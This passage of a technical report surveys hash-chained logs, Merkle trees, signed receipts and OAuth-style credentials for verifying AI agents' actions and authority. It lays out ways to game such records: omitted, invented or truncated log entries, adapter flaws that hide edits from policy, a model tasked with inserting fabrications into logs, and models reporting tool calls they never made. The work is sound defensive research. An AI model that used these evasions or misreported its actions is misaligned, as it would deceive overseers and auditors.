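| Five harnesses with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the model | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with exemptions added later |
| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses with GPT-5.5, under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The false alarms in the DeepSeek test are a weakness. Most came from the last tool output of a run, which the harness never sends back to the model, so the proxy never receives it. Dai and colleagues had already exempted this case for one log format and extended the exemption to two more after reading the logs, so the figure of 1 in 115 overstates how well the method did. The GPT-5.5 tests are better evidence because the rules and exemptions were set before the first run.

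The zeros in the table refer to the search for inventions and rewordings. The search for omissions correctly flagged 15 of the 84 clean logs, because SWE-agent had dropped calls from all 15. When Dai and colleagues compared 199 clean logs with ledgers from the wrong runs, the program flagged every one, so the rules were not simply too loose to catch anything.

They also gave DeepSeek the rules, the exemptions and the ledger entries, and asked it to add one fabrication to each of 100 logs. None of its 65 attempts with new wording succeeded. The other 35 repeated a genuine sentence from the same run, and all passed, because the program checked only whether the sentence had ever occurred. Dai and colleagues closed this gap after the first 50 attempts by letting each ledger entry support only one log entry. In the second round, the repaired program caught all 50 attempts, even though DeepSeek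 had been told about the repair. But it also flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness, where the original had flagged none. It still accepts some repeated tool outputs, because a harness may store those twice for legitimate reasons. If approvals reach an agent as tool outputs, a harness might be able to copy a genuine approval next to an action that the approval didn't cover.

A harness can also give the model the same false information it writes in the log. Dai and colleagues built one that replaced a failed test result with a passing one before either the model or the log received it. The proxy also stored the false result, because the harness had sent it. The monitor on the machine had separately stored the exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. The exit code exposed the substitution in all 11 runs with a failure to hide and raised no alarm in 14 honest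 runs. For the document agent, the mail gateway's delivery record would serve the same purpose.

Whoever runs the ledger could still rewrite it, but the company that serves the model holds its own copy of each call, which can be checked against the ledger. For the three harnesses in the main GPT-5.5 test, all 708 copies matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the company returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.

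The most important gap for proving authority is that the program does not check the prompts a harness writes, because neither recorder captures where they came from. A harness could send the model a made-up user instruction to email the press, and the ledger would still store it. To show that the user really gave the instruction, the firm would need a record from the user's side of the interface.

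### From linked timestamps to trusted clocks

Dai and colleagues protect their ledger with a hash chain and outside timestamps, techniques that go back 35 years. They need the timestamps because someone with full control of a log can rebuild its whole chain.

In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta addressed the underlying problem of how to date a digital document without trusting its author or the dating service. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) describes their two solutions. In the linking scheme, a service chains together the hashes of all its clients' documents, so it can't feasibly backdate a document. In the random-witness scheme, several other clients date and sign the hash. The hash determines which clients sign, so the author can't pick friendly ones.

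The chain still needs a public point that nobody can change. Bayer and colleagues suggested newspaper advertisements, because libraries keep copies in many places. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used the scheme since 1995, and its current hash appears in the *New York Times*.

A published hash proves that a document existed by a certain date, which is what a verifier needs to know about a grant. Suppose the authorization server's latest hash had appeared in a newspaper on 5 March. The firm could not later add a grant dated 4 March to cover the press email of 6 March, because the altered log would no longer produce the published hash. Proving that a document is no older than a certain date requires it to contain something nobody could have known earlier. For example, an approval that includes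 the hash of the final attachment can't be older than that attachment.

Most systems now use a timestamp authority instead of a newspaper. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard, the operator sends the authority a hash and gets back a signed token that contains the hash and the time. The authority doesn't need to see the document, but the verifier has to trust the authority's clock and signing key. Sharif's log format has a field for these tokens.

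A timestamp can also preserve a signature's value as evidence after the signing key leaks. Bayer and colleagues point out that this works if someone timestamps the document and its signature together while the key is still secure. An approval signed and timestamped in March would therefore still be good evidence if the key were stolen in June.

### Untrusted loggers and Merkle trees

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, considered an intruder who takes over the machine that holds the log. Their method stops the intruder from reading earlier entries, or from changing or destroying them undetected. It depends on changing the key with every entry. The patent *Event auditing system* describes how the machine derives each key by hashing the one before:

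Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ)

The machine protects entry i with Kᵢ, hashes Kᵢ to get the next key, and then erases Kᵢ. An intruder who arrives at entry 50 finds K₅₀ but can't run the hash function backwards to get K₄₉, so can't forge a new version of entry 49. A trusted party that kept the starting key can recompute all the keys and check the log. This protects the entries a firm's harness wrote before it was hacked, but it doesn't help if the harness was untrustworthy from the start, because that harness has held every key.

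*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) drops the assumption that the logger was ever honest. Clients send events to the logger, which publishes a signed commitment after each one, a short value that fixes the whole log up to that point. Auditors demand proof that particular events are still in the log and that each new commitment extends the earlier ones. At least one auditor must be honest, and the checks must continue, because whoever runs the logger can safely change any entry they know nobody will check.

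With an ordinary hash chain, proving that one event is present in a log of 80 million could take an 800 MB extract. Crosby and Wallach's prototype did it with 3 KB by arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, a program hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. The root changes if any record changes.

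Suppose the document agent's log has four entries: an email to the lawyer (e₁), a summary (e₂), the press email (e₃) and another summary (e₄). The tree is then:

a = H(e₁), b = H(e₂), c = H(e₃), d = H(e₄)

p = H(a, b), q = H(c, d)

R₄ = H(p, q)

A customer who holds only the root R₄ wants proof that the press email is in the log. The firm supplies e₃ and the two hashes d and p. The customer then takes three steps:

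1. Hash the entry to get c = H(e₃).
2. Combine it with its neighbour to get q = H(c, d).
3. Compute H(p, q) and compare the result with R₄.

If they match, the press email is in the log that R₄ fixes. This is called an inclusion proof. The customer doesn't need to see the other three entries, which might concern other clients. The number of extra hashes grows very slowly with the length of the log. A log of four entries requires two, and a log of 80 million requires about 27.

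A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains the shorter one. Suppose the customer stored the root R₃ = H(p, c) on the evening of 6 March, when the log had only three entries. The firm now supplies p, c and d. The customer checks that H(p, c) equals the old root and that H(p, H(c, d)) equals the new one. If both match, the first three entries have not changed.

Now suppose the firm deletes the press email, moves e₄ into third place and adds a new entry e₅ with hash f. The new root is H(p, H(d, f)). To show that the new log extends the one with root R₃, the firm needs a single hash for the third entry that works in both calculations. R₃ requires c and the new root requires d, so the firm would have to break the hash function to forge a proof.

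Inclusion proofs can only show that an entry is present, but the case against the press email depends on a grant being absent. Crosby and Wallach also designed a search whose results an auditor can check for missing entries. Their method labels entries with attributes and includes the labels in the tree. If the authorization server labelled grants by recipient, a verifier could ask for every grant that named the newspaper and confirm that the server had left none out. The search would still cover only logged grants.

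### Witnesses and transparency logs

A dishonest logger can keep two versions of a log and show one to a customer and the other to a regulator. Each version is internally consistent, so its proofs succeed. To counter this, Crosby and Wallach propose that clients and auditors exchange the commitments they receive, or that the logger publish each commitment where everyone sees the same one.

Witness signatures let a verifier check this later. Before an outside organisation signs a new root, it requires a consistency proof between that root and the last one it signed. A verifier can insist on signatures from several such organisations, so the firm would have to persuade enough of them to sign both versions of the log to maintain two.

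Certificate Transparency applies these ideas to the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. Public append-only logs record the certificates, and anyone can request inclusion and consistency proofs. *Right to History* (2026) reports that the system covers billions of certificates and that engineers have adapted its tree structure for encryption keys and software packages. The paper applies the same structure to agents' actions on a computer. *NovaFabric* (2026) signs the record of a complete agent session, adds an RFC 3161 timestamp and enters the result in a Merkle log.

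Major browsers enforce Certificate Transparency by rejecting new certificates that lack a log's signed promise to record them, so an unlogged certificate is of little use. These agent systems have no such check, and an unlogged email still reaches its recipient. A mail gateway could add one by refusing to deliver any message from the agent without proof of a log entry. Otherwise the cryptography protects only what reaches the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines hash chains, Merkle trees and blockchain anchoring for agents, explicitly does not aim to ensure that the log is complete.

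Who runs the log also matters. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems may reveal tampering but does not remove the need to trust the operator. Customers therefore need to know both whether the firm uses a Merkle tree and who outside the firm holds its roots.

### How much a checkpoint protects

Each entry in a hash chain stores a hash of the one before it, but no entry stores a hash of the last one. If someone deletes the newest entries, the shorter chain is still valid. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on a system that logs permission decisions for coding agents. The test log had 600 entries, and an outside auditor held checkpoints from entries 200 and 400.

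| Change to the log | Check of the chain alone | Check against the checkpoint at 400 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accepts | Accepts |
| Cut to 550 entries | Accepts | Accepts |
| Cut to 350 entries | Accepts | Exposes the cut |
| Entry 100 edited | Exposes the edit | Exposes the edit |

The log passed the chain check after both cuts. The checkpoint exposed the cut to 350 because 350 entries can't reproduce a fingerprint of 400. It could not expose the cut to 550, which left the first 400 entries intact. The number of entries that can be cut from the end without detection is the current length of the log minus its length at the last checkpoint that an outsider holds, which here is 600 − 400 = 200.

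After cutting the log to 450 entries, the operator could also write 150 new ones to bring it back to 600. The new chain would verify and still match the checkpoint at 400, so the operator could rewrite or delete anything after that point without being detected. If the operator had recomputed the hashes after editing entry 100, only the checkpoint would have exposed the edit.

More frequent checkpoints shrink the exposed stretch, and each one requires little data and time. In Zhou's measurements, a checkpoint had 191 or 192 bytes of data to publish, whatever the length of the log, and took about 0.2 seconds to prepare for 1,000 entries and 1.1 seconds for 50,000. But the released program doesn't publish checkpoints by itself, so the operator has to set up a service that does. If that service fails, the exposed stretch keeps growing until publishing resumes, whatever interval the operator has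 promised.

### Ways to game a log

An operator or harness has several ways to produce a log that passes these checks but doesn't reflect what happened, and some of them look like ordinary maintenance.

- **Omission.** A harness can simply never write an entry, and an operator can remove one later under cover of data protection. In Sharif's format, a placeholder replaces a record that someone has erased for privacy reasons, and it stores the original hash so that the rest of the chain still verifies. The chain no longer protects the text of the placeholder, so a verifier learns that a record existed but has to take the operator's word for what it was. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents, avoids most of this problem by computing its chain from the decision and a hash of the content. The operator can then destroy the content while the decision remains provable.

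- **Invention.** After a complaint, a harness could add an entry for a policy check that never took place and mark it as written before the email. A verifier can test this by comparing an outside timestamp on the entry with the gateway's delivery time. A timestamp from after the delivery doesn't prove that the entry is false, but it does remove any proof that the check came first.

- **Truncation.** Sharif's format ends each session with a closing record that gives the number of entries, which should make a missing tail obvious. But sessions also end when software crashes. In that case a monitoring program writes a substitute closing record. An operator who cuts off the last entries can therefore present the result as a crash, and a verifier should look for other signs of one, such as an outage that users noticed.

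- **Rebuilding a chain that nobody has anchored.** An operator with no outside checkpoints can rewrite the whole log, recompute every hash and only then publish a checkpoint. From that day on, the checkpoint protects the false version. Its date is therefore as important as its validity: a checkpoint from 20 March is no evidence that the entries for 6 March were honest when the firm published it.

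- **Acting outside the recorded path.** In Dai and colleagues' early runs, the harness had access to the ledger's database login and could have written entries in the monitor's name, although none of the five harnesses did. For the GPT-5.5 runs, they gave each recorder its own login and confined the harness to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy. No connection by any other route succeeded in the 84 runs of the main test. An operator who wants to rely on a log needs similar evidence that its agent was confined for the whole period, including any time when an engineer lifted the restrictions to fix a fault.

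## Signed receipts and who signs them

A receipt is a signed statement about one action or decision. Anyone with the signer's public key can check it without access to the system that issued it. The firm that runs the document agent could therefore give a customer the receipt for a single email and keep the rest of its log private. How much that receipt helps prove authority depends on what it contains and who signed it.

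### What a receipt has to contain

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies what a system must do if it intercepts an agent's actions before they take effect. One requirement is a signed receipt for every action, including those the system blocks. For the press email, the receipt's main fields would contain the following.

| Subject | Required fields | Content for the press email |
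|---|---|---|
| Action | Tool, operation, parameters, time | The press address, the attachment and the time of the request |
| Identities | Human user, service account, agent, and their privileges | The user whose task it was, and the mail account |
| Policy | The policy that matched, and the reason | P-7 and why it led to this decision |
| Decision | Allow, deny, modify, pause for approval, or defer | Whether the system let the email go |
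| Approver | Who decided, what they decided, and when, if a person was involved | A person's approval, if there was one |
| Outcome | The result and any error | Whether the mail system accepted the email |

The receipt must also include what the agent had already done and read in the session. An email that looks harmless by itself may be a leak if the agent has just opened a customer database.

Errico requires the policy that matched but doesn't mention its version. If the firm tightened P-7 between versions 2 and 3, a receipt that names only P-7 leaves open which rules the system applied. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, closes this gap with an optional hash of the policy:

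policy digest = H(policy engine, file names, hash of each file)

If the issuer publishes the policy files, an outsider can repeat the calculation and identify the exact rules the receipt refers to. The system may have kept applying an old version by mistake, so an auditor also needs to know which version was in force on the day the agent acted.

The two specifications conflict over arguments. Errico requires the action's parameters, while Farley forbids raw tool arguments in a receipt because they may contain private data. A receipt that met only Farley's minimum would show that the system allowed the email tool, but not who the email was for. An optional hash of the tool's input would tie the receipt to this recipient and attachment, but only for a verifier who can get the email from elsewhere. Farley's separate "action reference", which links receipts from different systems, would not identify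 the recipient or attachment, because it is a hash of only the agent, the type of action, the required scope and the time. Two emails sent at the same moment could therefore share a reference even if one went to the lawyer and the other to the press.

The names in a receipt are only as reliable as the checks on them. Errico requires the system to validate each identity, including that it hasn't been revoked, and to deny or flag actions it can't attribute. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) makes the agent's and user's names optional and describes them as "attribution, not authentication", because the signer fills them in. *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026) quotes another draft's minimum list for audit events, which includes the agent, user, tool, decision and time, but not an approver or a policy.

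### When the agent or its harness signs

The harness is a convenient place to create receipts because it already makes every tool call. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the harness runs the tool, signs a receipt with hashes of the input and output, and passes the receipt's identifier to the model. The receipts are meant to catch a model that reports a tool call it never made. The model can't access the signing key, so it can't produce a receipt for an invented call.

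A dishonest harness can still forge receipts, because it holds the key. Basu's receipts also use a message authentication code instead of a digital signature. The same secret key creates and checks the code, so an auditor who can verify the receipts could also forge them. The receipts are adequate for checking a model inside one system, but they can't settle a dispute between the firm and an outsider.

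Moving the key out of the agent's own process helps somewhat, because an agent that can't reach the key can't sign its own receipts. Sahu's signer is an enforcement point on the same machine as the agent, so the verifier must still trust whoever controls that machine.

Errico compares several places to put such a component. Code inside the agent's software can read the user's original instruction and the whole conversation, which helps it check whether an action fits the task. But a bug or malicious code might bypass it and leave a tool call without a receipt. A monitor in the operating system's kernel is much harder to bypass, but it detects only low-level operations such as opening a connection. It can't distinguish an encrypted email to the lawyer from one to the press, so Errico does not accept a kernel monitor as sufficient by itself. When a vendor hosts the agent, the customer can supply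 the policy but has to trust the vendor to check every action against it and wait for the result before acting.

### How CATP gets from a decision to a receipt

Zhou designed CATP to link a permission decision made at the harness to a receipt that someone can check later. It works with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and proceeds as follows:

1. Before running a tool, the harness sends CATP the proposed call. A small program called an adapter converts the call into a common format, which Zhou calls the normalized action.
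2. CATP loads the policy and applies its rules in order until one matches. It also computes a hash, or commitment, for both the policy and the normalized action.
3. CATP saves the action to disk, then adds the decision and both commitments to a hash-chained log and makes sure that they have reached the disk.
4. Only then does CATP return permission. If the write fails, it blocks the action.
5. At some later time, CATP issues a receipt. It copies the decision and commitments from the log entry and signs them, without consulting the current policy file, which may have changed.
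6. The verifier receives the receipt together with the log up to that entry and the full normalized action. The verifier checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares the receipt with the entry.

CATP saves its decision before granting permission, so that a crash can't leave an action with no record of why CATP allowed it. When Zhou made the log read-only, CATP blocked the action as intended, but the tests did not include a power failure. The receipt can't prove that CATP saved the decision first, so the verifier has to trust the harness, CATP, the operating system and the holder of the signing key.

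Zhou then tested whether CATP's verifier would detect a receipt that contradicted its evidence. The test had one valid case and twelve faulty ones, all with valid signatures made with a test key. The verifier wrongly accepted five of the faulty cases, in which the receipt's decision, tool, reason, matching rule or time differed from the log entry it referred to. It had checked that the signature was valid and the log was intact, but had not compared these five fields. Once Zhou added the comparisons, the verifier handled all thirteen cases correctly. Only someone who held the key, such as an operator, could have made these receipts.

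A second problem arises before CATP computes any hash. Programs receive their arguments as a list, and the Codex adapter joins the list into one line of text. Zhou gave it two commands that print text, one with the single argument "a b" and the other with two arguments, "a" and "b". Run directly, the commands print "a b" and "ab", but the adapter turned both into the same normalized action with the same commitment. With a command that deletes files, the same flaw could make deleting one file called "old notes" look identical to deleting two files called "old" and "notes". No later check of the receipt can recover the difference. Zhou used artificial inputs and did not show that anyone could exploit the flaw in a current version of Codex, but the corrected release of CATP still has it.

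Adapters can also hide an action from the policy. A rule against writing to a folder named "secrets" blocked Claude Code's tool for writing files but let a Codex edit through, because the edit arrived as a block of text with no separate field for the file's path. A receipt for that edit would be accurate and pass every check, even though the rule was meant to block the edit.

In eight tests with the real Claude Code and Codex programs, both followed every decision that CATP returned. A script chose the tool calls in place of a model. Applying the policy and saving the decision added a median of about 85 ms to each call. Including the time to start the program, each decision took about 230 ms, which would add up to 23 seconds over 100 tool calls. Verifying a receipt took a median of about 174 ms.

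### When an operator's gateway signs

A gateway sits between the agent and its tools, so it can refuse a call and sign the refusal. Farley's reference software is a proxy for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent never holds the proxy's signing key, so a compromised harness can't sign a false decision in the proxy's name. If the proxy is the only route to the tools, the harness can't bypass it.

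Agents can often act without going through a protocol gateway. Errico notes that the gateway misses direct web requests, database connections, local files and shell commands. It also receives the user's original request only if the harness passes it on, and a dishonest harness could pass on something else. The verifier must also trust the operator, who runs the gateway and controls its signing key. The security product Pipelock, for instance, signs receipts in a separate process that the operator deploys. Its makers plan a version with an independent witness but had not released it by May 2026.

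A gateway's signature is strongest as evidence of a decision. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) ties the decision to the exact bytes of the request before it is sent to the tool, so the component that sends the request can compare it with the record. This addresses a weakness identified by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, who note that a harness may get approval for one request and execute another. If the sending component makes the comparison, a harness with approval to email the lawyer couldn't use the same record to email the press.

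### When the receiving service signs

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that the agent and its operator should not be the ones to record what the agent did. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service that receives the agent's call signs the receipt. An outside mail provider, for example, would sign for the press email. The steps are:

1. The agent presents an authorization token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The issuer of the token has signed it, so the agent can't substitute another key.
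2. The service verifies the token and carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The service writes a short record with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the time, and whether the request succeeded, failed or was denied.
4. It encrypts this record so that only the owner can read it, then signs the result.
5. It publishes the signed receipt in a public transparency log, which returns an inclusion proof.

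In symbols:

receipt = Sign(service's private key, Encrypt(owner's public key, record))

To reconstruct what the agent did, the owner searches the log for receipts that carry the hash of the agent's token, checks each proof and signature, and decrypts the records.

Figuera assumes an adversary who controls the agent, the operator's systems and the network between them, and can edit any of the operator's logs. The adversary lacks the services' signing keys and the owner's decryption key, and at least one of the services is honest. Under these assumptions, the operator can't forge a receipt for an action that never happened or alter a receipt after the service has signed it.

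The model works best when the owner and the operator are different parties. The firm in the email case is both, so a customer who suspects it would need its help to decrypt the receipts. Figuera suggests encrypting each receipt to a regulator as well, but has not built this.

A Sello receipt is also better evidence of what an agent did than of whether it had permission, because the required fields don't include a policy or an approver. The token hash links the email to a credential, but the verifier still has to find out whether that credential allowed an email to the press.

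The cryptography takes little computing time. On a laptop with an Apple M2 chip, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 ms and verifying one took 0.28 ms. Each receipt was 467 bytes, and checking 100,000 would take about 32 seconds. The tests used a simulated log on the same machine, so the timings exclude the time needed to reach a real log. A service can answer the agent first and publish the receipt afterwards. This avoids delay, but a crash could leave a completed action without a receipt.

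Figuera acknowledges several limits of Sello. An agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, so its owner can't distinguish it from an agent that did nothing. As a possible remedy, certain services could publish a regular signal whether or not the agent calls them, but the operator might be able to block those signals too. A service that colludes with the operator can sign a false receipt. The owner might notice that other services involved in the supposed action have no matching receipts, but this would only justify suspicion. The log's operator could also withhold receipts, returning ten when twenty exist, and all ten would still verify.

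The biggest obstacle is that services have no reason to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. That could change if a law required receipts, if payment systems paid only services that issued them, or if customers were willing to pay more for such services. Sello shows that this kind of evidence is technically feasible, but until something changes, an operator can't count on its suppliers to provide it.

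### When both ends sign

A record signed by both the caller and the service shows that the holders of both keys committed to the same account of the call. If the harness had recorded the lawyer as the recipient and the mail provider had recorded the press, they would have had no common record to sign. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) lets the caller add a signature to the record of a call. The open-source project Signet introduced a related scheme in which the tool server signs its response with its own key. Figuera's comparison marks Signet as lacking a signature by the receiving service, which seems to contradict Figuera's own description of Signet.

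The verifier still has to establish that the two signers are independent. Under Farley's useful test for outside evidence attached to a receipt, the verifier must get the second key from a source other than the receipt, check the signature with it, and know that the key belongs to a party that the receipt's signer doesn't control. Two different keys are not enough, because one firm can own both. In the email case, the same firm owns the agent's key and the mail gateway's key.

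The second signature is optional in xkumakichi's format. If it is missing, the caller may have disputed the record, or its software may not support the feature.

### The competing internet drafts

Many of these formats were submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force as proposals in 2026. They differ partly in when someone signs. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) has the user sign the agent's limits before the agent starts work. Munoz and Farley have a policy system sign its decision on a particular request. Sahu's receipt states whether the action succeeded, so the signer can complete it only after the action.

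They also package the records differently. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) puts a whole session into one file with a program that verifies it. Sahu links each receipt to the exact bytes of the one before, so verifiers don't have to agree on how to reformat a receipt before hashing it. Sahu also requires verification to work offline, for customers whose machines have no network connection.

Several drafts build on SCITT, an architecture for registering signed statements in transparency logs. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) has the operator issue the records and gives a separate role to an independent party, which, according to Sahu, keeps the log. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) states that a valid receipt does not establish that a named person authorized the exact action beforehand, that the system receiving the command succeeded, or that any physical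 effect followed. *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) matches receipt fields to European and American rules.

None of these receipt formats is an internet standard. They are individual drafts, which people can submit without the task force adopting or endorsing them, and each version expires after at most six months. Stone's version expired in September 2026 and Emirdag's in October. Toraman's draft is labeled "Standards Track", but the task force's page for it shows no intended status. The SCITT architecture did become an RFC in June 2026, but it covers how to register a statement and does not specify what a receipt about an agent should contain.

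People already use some of the drafts. Farley lists eleven implementations that together get more than 10,000 downloads a month, and Sahu's format is in commercial software for Apple computers. A customer who accepts such receipts should name the exact version of the draft in the contract, because the rules change between versions. Toraman's second version, for example, rejects some receipts that the first allowed.

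### Keeping and checking the keys

To rely on a signature, a verifier has to know whose key made it. If the receipt supplies the public key, a forger can generate a new pair of keys, sign a false receipt with the private key and enclose the public one, and the signature will verify. Farley therefore forbids verifiers to rely on an enclosed key unless a trusted outside source confirms it. The rule was added to the draft after a public test of an earlier version exposed the problem. Sahu's receipts enclose the key, but the verifier must compare it with a copy obtained separately.

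Stone's session file contains both the public key and the program that checks the log. Someone who falsified the log could also replace the program with one that always reports success. A verifier should obtain both the software and the key independently.

Tamper-resistant hardware can stop an intruder from copying the private key, but not from requesting signatures while they have access to the system. As Sahu puts it, the key "signs whatever it is given", so an intruder who can run code with the signer's privileges can produce a false history without copying the key.

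Sello relies on a signed registry that lists each service's public key. The registry keeps old keys so that old receipts can still be verified after a service changes its key. The registry adds another party to trust, because whoever signs it could list a false key under the mail provider's name. Owners may also use a stored copy of the registry for up to 24 hours, so they might accept a key that has been revoked in the meantime.

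### Ways to game receipts

The simplest way to cheat is to sign a false statement with a genuine key, but an operator can also mislead with a true statement. Suppose a proxy refuses the press email and signs a receipt for the refusal, and the agent then sends the same file through a webmail site. The firm could show the receipt as proof that it had stopped the email. As Farley points out, such a receipt records only a decision. It doesn't show whether the tool ran after an "allow" or whether the agent gave up after a "deny".

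An operator can make a weak receipt look stronger by attaching someone else's signature. In Farley's format, an outside authority can sign a claim such as "data rights: satisfied". The signed claim doesn't identify the tool or the decision, so an operator can attach the same genuine claim to many receipts. The verifier has to work out whether the claim is relevant to the email in question.

Vague statements leave room for changes after signing. Stone computes the hash of each log entry from these fields:

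hᵢ = H(entry number, session, action type, tool, cost, time, hᵢ₋₁)

The signature covers these hashes. Stone states that changing any field of an entry breaks the chain, but the formula leaves out the tool's inputs and outputs, so an operator could change the recipient of the press email to the lawyer's address and both the chain and the signature would still verify. The signed part would show only that the agent used the email tool at a certain time.

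An operator could also try to disown a damaging receipt by falsely reporting its signing key stolen, since every receipt signed with a compromised key becomes suspect. A customer could counter this with an outside timestamp showing that the receipt existed before the alleged theft.

The date inside a receipt is only its signer's claim, so Sello limits one form of backdating by using the time the transparency log recorded the receipt. Suppose a thief steals a service's key on 1 March and the service revokes it from 10 March. If the thief dates a receipt 20 February but publishes it on 12 March, it fails because the log recorded it after the revocation. A false receipt that the thief publishes on 5 March still passes. The service could set the revocation back to 1 March, but that would also invalidate its genuine receipts from those nine days.

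An operator can also choose what to show. Farley offers an optional mode in which the issuer puts the fields of a receipt into a Merkle tree and reveals only some of them, each with an inclusion proof. This protects private data, but the issuer could reveal that the system allowed an email and withhold the reason. For outside evidence, Farley requires the issuer to reveal an entry together with its source or not at all. The verifier still can't assume that no other entries exist.

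A chain of receipts can also lose its newest whole receipts, as easily as a log can lose its newest entries. Farley warns that the most recent receipt is usually the one an operator would prefer to hide. Only an outside checkpoint that covers the missing receipts would reveal that they are gone.

Only the owner of a Sello receipt can read it, but Sello makes receipts harder to hide. The public log shows an unencrypted hash of the agent's token with every receipt. A court that obtained the token could search for that hash and count the receipts, as long as the log returned them all. If the owner had decrypted only nine of ten receipts, the court could ask for the tenth.

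## Credentials that show authority was granted

A receipt can identify the credential an agent used, but a verifier still has to find out what that credential allowed and who granted it. Many online services let people give programs limited access through OAuth 2.0, an authorization framework widely used before AI agents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a calendar service that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The traveller approves this once, and the service keeps its access while the traveller is away. Continuing access becomes a problem when the program is an agent that decides for itself how to use it.

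### How an OAuth grant works

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how an agent can obtain such access from a user. Suppose an employee asks an agent to arrange meetings, and the agent needs the employee's calendar:

1. The agent sends the employee's browser to the authorization server with a request for certain permissions, or scopes, such as "calendar.read".
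2. The employee signs in to the server, preferably with a passkey, and approves the request. The server returns a code to the agent through the browser.
3. The agent proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token. It never receives the employee's password.
4. The agent presents the token to the calendar service, which checks that the token is genuine and covers the operation.
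5. The token stops working when it expires, or earlier if someone revokes it.

In a common token format, one field identifies the agent and another identifies the employee. Other fields specify the service that should accept the token, the scopes and the expiry time. Kasselman and colleagues require the harness to keep the token away from the model, because hidden instructions in a web page could make the model reveal it.

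A token lets an agent use a service, but it is much less useful as evidence later. Services can't read some tokens and have to ask the authorization server whether they are currently valid. That query won't help an auditor months after the token has expired. Services should also avoid logging full tokens, since a thief could use them, and Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging an identifier or a hash instead. The auditor therefore depends on the authorization server's records to learn what the employee approved and when. If the operator runs that server, as the firm in the email case does, the auditor has to trust the operator.

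A signed token doesn't change when someone revokes it, so its signature still verifies afterwards. To establish whether the agent had authority when it made a call, a verifier needs the times of both the call and the revocation. Services must stop accepting the token once they receive notice of the revocation, but the agent may make a few more calls before the notice arrives.

### Who signs for the user

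South and colleagues argue that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has permitted. An agent that logs in with its user's credentials reveals none of this. In one of their examples, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal and gets the physician's full access. One patient's record includes a video that the agent can't process. The agent suggests a diagnosis from the text alone, and the physician overlooks the agent's standard warning that it did not use all the information. A credential that listed the agent's limits would have let the portal ask for a human review.

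One design uses three tokens. The user's ID token comes from an identity provider, as in an ordinary login. An agent ID token describes the agent and can list its capabilities and limitations. A delegation token permits this agent to act for this user. It refers to both ID tokens, for instance by hash, and contains the scope limits along with an expiry time or a means of revocation.

The delegation token is better evidence of the user's approval than an ordinary access token because the user signs it, whereas the authorization server issues the access token. A firm that runs its own server could issue an access token in the name of an employee who had approved nothing, but it could not forge the employee's signature without the employee's key. An employer may manage its staff's keys, though, so a verifier should find out who controlled the signing key.

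Kasselman and colleagues take a more conservative approach in their draft on the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which combines existing standards and adds no new protocol. Lombardo argues in *Assembly Required* that the standards already exist and that the real problem is an "assembly gap". The AIMS draft is also the source of the rule that a confirmation in a chat interface is not authorization. WIMSE, the Internet Engineering Task Force's working group on the identity of running software, has adopted the draft as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. AIMS is therefore further along than the individual drafts for receipts, but it isn't yet a standard.

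AIMS includes a partial remedy for tokens that allow too much. A service can exchange the agent's access token for a transaction token to use within its own systems. The transaction token is valid for one transaction with fixed details, such as the amount, so someone who steals it can't use it for a larger payment. But the protection starts only at the exchange, so if the agent requested the wrong payment, the transaction token will be for that payment.

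### Chains that can only narrow authority

Agents often pass work to other agents, but ordinary signed tokens don't work well for this because nobody can change them after signing. As *CAPMAS* (2026) points out, an agent that wants to share only part of its access has to hand over the whole token or ask the authorization server for a narrower one. *CAPMAS* uses tokens that the holder can restrict without contacting the server. In its example, an orchestrator agent limits a token to the "Projects" part of a database and passes it to a manager agent, which makes it read-only before passing it to a database agent.

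*AGENTCAP* (2026) states the rule for such a handover mathematically. Let a be the permitted action, r the resource, b the budget of calls, e the expiry time and d the number of further handovers allowed. A child token, marked with a prime, is valid only if:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

If each token in a chain satisfies this rule relative to the one before it, the last token can't allow more than the first. The chain must also end, because d falls with every handover.

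Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, applies the same idea to what the paper calls invocation-bound capability tokens. Each agent that delegates work adds a signed block to the token, which leaves the earlier blocks in place. One of Prakash's examples has three links:

| Link | Signer | Recipient | Tools | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person or system that starts the task | Orchestrator | All, with the right to delegate | $5.00 |
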